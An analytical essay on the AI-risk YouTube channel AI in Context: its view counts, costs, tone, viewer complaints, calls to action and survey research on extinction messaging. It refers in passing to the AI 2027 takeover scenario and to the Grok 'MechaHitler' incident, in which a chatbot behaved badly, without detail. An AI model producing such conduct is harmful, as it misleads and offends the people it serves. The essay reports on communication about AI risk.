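The main difficulty with Messinger's third reason is that most people don't see the whole story. The average viewing time was about 10 minutes for the first video and 13.5 for the second. Averages like these can combine many people who leave almost at once with others who stay to the end. The argument works for people who stay, but the first few minutes need to make sense without the ending because they are all that everyone else sees.

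Long videos also take time to make, and Messinger takes the possibility of AI advancing soon seriously enough that averaging more than three months per video seems bad. Messinger was unsure whether to aim for something as frequent as one a week. The third video came out about five months after the second. The team had chosen not to publish over the holidays and had tried something more ambitious.

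### Messinger's guesses about what worked

Messinger attributes the first video's success to a long list of things, including the topic, the story, the cinematic look, a strong opening, an emotional ending, Floyd's charm and the serious researchers it cites. Messinger guesses that the second did less well for three reasons:

- People shared it less. About 4% of the first video's traffic came from outside YouTube, against 1.1% for the second.
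- It had less of an emotional climax, and the story "trails off" in the second half.
- A new channel's second video is less of a novelty than its first.

Messinger is open about being uncertain, and two videos are too few to separate this many causes. Messinger lists the weak second half as a reason for fewer views, but also puts "a completely satisfying arc" among the things that probably matter less. People on average watched a larger share of the second video, which is odd if its story was the problem. Messinger saw no clear effect on views from the praise of a famous YouTuber, Hank Green, though it may have brought in subscribers.

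The topic is the best-supported explanation, because some of the evidence comes from other channels. The BBC World Service's video about AI 2027 did unusually well for that channel, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average. Neither had Floyd, Brooks or the cinematic look. If the scenario itself explains much of the success, other communicators may learn more from how the team chose its first story than from how it filmed it.

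## How alarming to sound, what to ask of viewers and how to judge the result

For its first story, the team chose AI 2027, which can end with everyone dead. A presenter can still tell it gravely, drily or in a panic. Messinger's comments on tone are mostly about what seems to have worked.

In the December 2025 retrospective, Messinger credits the videos' success partly to "emotional weight and heft" and partly to Floyd "coming off as earnest and neutral". The team also wanted some humour among the serious parts. These aims leave room for a lot of alarm, since someone can be earnest about being terrified. "Neutral" probably means being fair to the people and companies in the story, since the team thinks AI is heading somewhere dangerous.

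After testing many titles for the first two videos, Messinger guessed that lurid words like "dark reign" don't necessarily do better. This is limited evidence, and it doesn't show that calmer titles are more effective. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* is still a warning, and the second video's title mentions a disaster.

Matt Reardon, who had criticised the first video for lacking an argument, also worried that YouTube's algorithm might disfavour violent material. Many YouTubers think it does, and bleep words like "kill" for that reason. Messinger said the evidence from the MechaHitler video was mixed. The video didn't get onto YouTube's "hype" leaderboard despite having enough votes, which suggests that the algorithm disfavoured it, but it got a lot of views and its ratio of comments to views looked normal.

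### What viewers complained about

Some viewers of both videos accused the team of fear-mongering. The other complaints that Messinger collected from YouTube comments were different for each video:

- **AI 2027:** Some viewers disliked the framing of the US against China, and some found the video too speculative. Others thought it believed too much about AI, because language models are only "prediction tools" and can't reach superintelligence.
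- **MechaHitler:** Some viewers thought the video was too soft on Elon Musk, possibly for legal reasons. Others thought it was too hard on Musk, or called it "political" or "woke". Some also rejected the idea that nobody had intended to make Grok behave badly.

Both videos drew complaints of fear-mongering, even though the first is about a possible future and the second is about something that happened. So some viewers probably object to the warning itself, however well documented the story is.

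Messinger was pleased that the comments about Musk seemed balanced and that very few people seemed angry. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fairness, because an accurate account of someone's bad behaviour may annoy admirers much more than critics. But they do suggest the video didn't come across as a partisan attack, which matters for a channel aimed at undecided people.

Comments also come from a small minority of viewers, with about one for every 250 views on the first video. Of the people who rated that video, 97.3% gave it a like, but a viewer who finds a video alarmist can close it without rating it.

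The complaint about the US and China resembles a worry Messinger had before the channel existed. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who was starting an AI investment fund, published *Situational Awareness*, which argues that democracies should keep a lead over China in AI. In a forum note that June, Messinger worried, though less than in an earlier draft, that this approach would intensify the race. Messinger also called directing the US government's and military's attention to AGI "a huge move with unclear sign", meaning it could turn out good or bad. Alarming videos carry a similar risk, because a viewer newly frightened of superintelligence may want their own country to build it first rather than want everyone to slow down.

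### A very serious mood

Messinger's starkest statement about AI is the forum comment of 27 October 2026. Judging from the comment, the post it answered argued that EA is about finding and thinking about the best ways to do good, that 80,000 Hours was cutting off other views of what those are, and that some of its concerns were esoteric.

"I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI," Messinger wrote, adding that the same went for the reader, Messinger's parents and everyone else. Messinger agreed that EA should ask which actions do the most good, but said it is surely also about taking them. 80,000 Hours had long ranked problems, so having an opinion about priorities was not new. Messinger thought that the supposedly esoteric concerns of engineered pandemics and extreme concentration of power, such as a dictator with a superintelligent army, might be very near.

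Messinger recognised that the post's author wanted to protect something they both cared about, but said the post was "missing a very serious mood". Messinger was open to arguments from anyone who disputed the facts, but couldn't imagine being excited about a movement that looked at those facts and didn't jump into action.

The comment is meant for people who have heard the arguments for years, so it isn't a guide to how a video should sound to newcomers. But it makes the humour in the videos look deliberate. If the facts call for a very serious mood, the jokes about MechaHitler are probably there to keep people listening for longer.

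In 2023, Messinger made a different point, that a common policy message about AI leaves out how good aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) could be. The first video's four messages also leave this out. The two remarks are compatible, since a very good future is one more thing people could lose, but a communicator who took both seriously would say more about the benefits.

### Whether warnings of extinction make people act

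A survey of 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025 offers some discouraging evidence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

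Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- People become defensive when something reminds them of death. A message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss it.
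- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They acknowledge that they drew these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

The test is only partly relevant to AI in Context. It ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place may still persuade some people. It also measures what people said would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. Most importantly, a 40-minute story has time to make an abstract danger concrete, unlike a one-line warning. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded in raising public concern because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered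 the Second World War. That may be right, but the film could also have succeeded because it told a story.

Trippenbach and colleagues want mass political pressure, while 80,000 Hours has mainly tried to move people into particular careers. A message that has little effect on most people could still serve 80,000 Hours well if it strongly affects a few.

The research gives a better reason not to trust your own reaction. Trippenbach and colleagues think people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to stay effective when reminded of death. If so, the fear that motivates Messinger may instead make many viewers turn away.

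They propose starting instead with harms people already worry about, then using the resulting pressure to get general safeguards such as independent audits and testing before release. They admit campaigns could stall at something shallow, like age limits on chatbots. A video-maker who talks about jobs but mainly fears extinction would also have to mention that fear to pass the onion test.

The MechaHitler video is the closest the team has come to this approach, since it starts from a real, recent incident. It got less than a third of the first video's views. The lower view count isn't evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues, who say AI 2027 got attention, which doesn't automatically lead to action.

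### What to ask viewers to do

In September 2025, Messinger asked on the EA Forum whether organisations were ready for the readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book had about 5,000 advance orders. A chatbot estimated lifetime sales of 20,000 to 30,000 conservatively and 40,000 to 60,000 optimistically, with more than 100,000 possible if the book became part of a big public debate. Messinger didn't know whether that was a lot, and called this a major crux. Messinger thought the book might be a very big deal, but based this "mostly" on "vibes", such as the buzz, the endorsements and the billboards.

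If many readers did arrive wanting to help, Messinger thought the field could waste the opportunity by having nothing ready for them. The note suggests that organisations:

- repost the publicity for the book and add a way to get involved, if they offer a next step such as a course or training programme;
- ask the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, to put that next step on the book's website;
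- make a page called something like "So you just read the MIRI book?", which collects resources from several organisations and is easy to find by searching.

Three months later, Messinger's own team had a larger audience but had not settled on a call to action, which is what a video asks its viewers to do next. Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but "we aren't sure what".

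As part of its launch process, the team makes a landing page where interested viewers can find out more. Deciding what to put on the page is harder. Careers are the obvious choice for 80,000 Hours, and its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* offers free advice and job listings. But the videos are for anyone curious and undecided, and most of those people aren't about to become AI policy experts or safety researchers.

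Some forum members also objected that the first video led viewers to job listings at AI companies. The objection has some merit because the video warns that these companies are racing towards something dangerous, and a new employee may help them reach it. But someone has to do the safety and security work inside the companies. 80,000 Hours says its advice is about which jobs help reduce AI risk, which suggests judging each job by the work involved. A viewer who has just learned to ask about incentives might reasonably want to hear that reasoning before seeing the listings.

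In November 2026, 80,000 Hours published an answer for people who can't change jobs. Rob Wiblin, a host of its podcast, wrote it, so it isn't evidence of what Messinger's team would ask. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, proposes seven projects and tells readers to pick one and start that week. The first three are:

1. Tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about your concerns.
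2. Say what you think on social media, where bots are creating the impression that most people want to speed up the AI race.
3. Write to, call or visit your elected representatives.

Wiblin argues that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe AI is moving at a dangerous speed, but don't yet treat it as one of their most important issues. Politicians fear public opinion, especially being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. Wiblin thinks that if voters made AI risk a top priority, the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race to superintelligence, because the race depends on a few thousand experts and on very expensive machines in known locations.

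These requests suit a mass audience much better than a job listing. They also address a problem Trippenbach and colleagues identified, that people worry about AI when asked but rank it low among their concerns. Talking to a friend takes little effort, and viewers could start as soon as a video ends, though the team would find it hard to count how many did.

### Views, watch hours and costs

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025, the figures for the first two videos were:

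| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Stated cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

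Watch hours measure the total time all viewers spend watching a video, so six people who each watch ten minutes add up to one watch hour. The AI 2027 video had been out three months longer, but views of both videos had dropped a lot by then.

Before the second video came out, Messinger warned that everyone should expect "a lot of regression to the mean", meaning that an exceptional result is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The second video did get fewer views, although 2.7 million is still a lot for a new channel.

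Staff time makes up more than half of each total, at an implied rate of roughly $244 an hour. Messinger assumed that colleagues had spent about as long on the second video as on the first, but didn't ask them. The extra direct costs came from travel, props, and hiring a crew and studio in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The figures for the second video are not quite consistent. Dividing $174,000 by 419,000 hours gives about $0.42 per watch hour, rather than $0.39. And 2.7 million views at an average of 13.5 minutes would make about 600,000 watch hours, or about $0.29 per hour.

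These differences hardly matter next to the uncertainty about what a watch hour is worth. Messinger compares it with an hour that someone spends reading the 80,000 Hours website, and says reasonable estimates run from 1/3 as valuable to 1/300. If a watch hour is worth a third as much, it takes three of them to match one hour of reading, so you multiply the cost by three. At the other extreme you multiply it by 300:

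- For the AI 2027 video, $0.11 per watch hour becomes between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent reading hour.
- For the MechaHitler video, $0.39 becomes between $1.17 and $117.

Messinger says that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the lower end of the range for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but she doesn't give their costs. The comparison also assumes that an hour of reading does some good.

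### Whether anyone changed their mind

All these numbers measure attention. A watch hour counts the same whether the viewer was persuaded, already agreed or thought the video was nonsense. Subscribing is a better sign, since it shows that someone wants more videos, but it is still weak evidence of what they believe.

Comments might be more informative, and Messinger has suggested analysing them as a rough measure of how much and how well viewers engage. The retrospective includes benchmarks from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The videos' likes were healthy or strong by these benchmarks, while comments were at or just below the bottom of the typical range. The benchmarks may not be reliable, because Messinger thought Claude's figure for a solid average on long videos, 40–50% watched, was much too high.

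As anecdotal evidence, Messinger also reports that someone who interviews important people called the AI 2027 video the one thing that had gotten through to them. If that is right, a few viewers could matter more than millions of others, and the totals would not show it.

Stien, a commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators, asked what the team was evaluating for. Stien thought the existing figures would be great if the aim was awareness. If the team wanted public discussion, Stien suggested, it could ask viewers to comment with their worries and questions, then count the comments. If it wanted people to contact their representatives, it might need to change both the content and the call to action. Stien asked partly because personal experience or intuition leads many people to want more animal welfare documentaries, without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals.

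Messinger replied in January 2026 that Stien was basically right. "We don't yet have an end metric we've figured out," Messinger wrote, so the team didn't know how much impact it was having. Messinger called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have some clarity to share in the next quarter or two.

This is harder because the team hasn't decided what to ask viewers to do, so it can't yet count how many people followed through. Measuring beliefs first would be easier, since the first video had four definite messages. The team could show that video to some people who hadn't seen it, show others an unrelated video, and ask both groups a month later whether they thought superintelligence was plausible and whether things were on track to go well.
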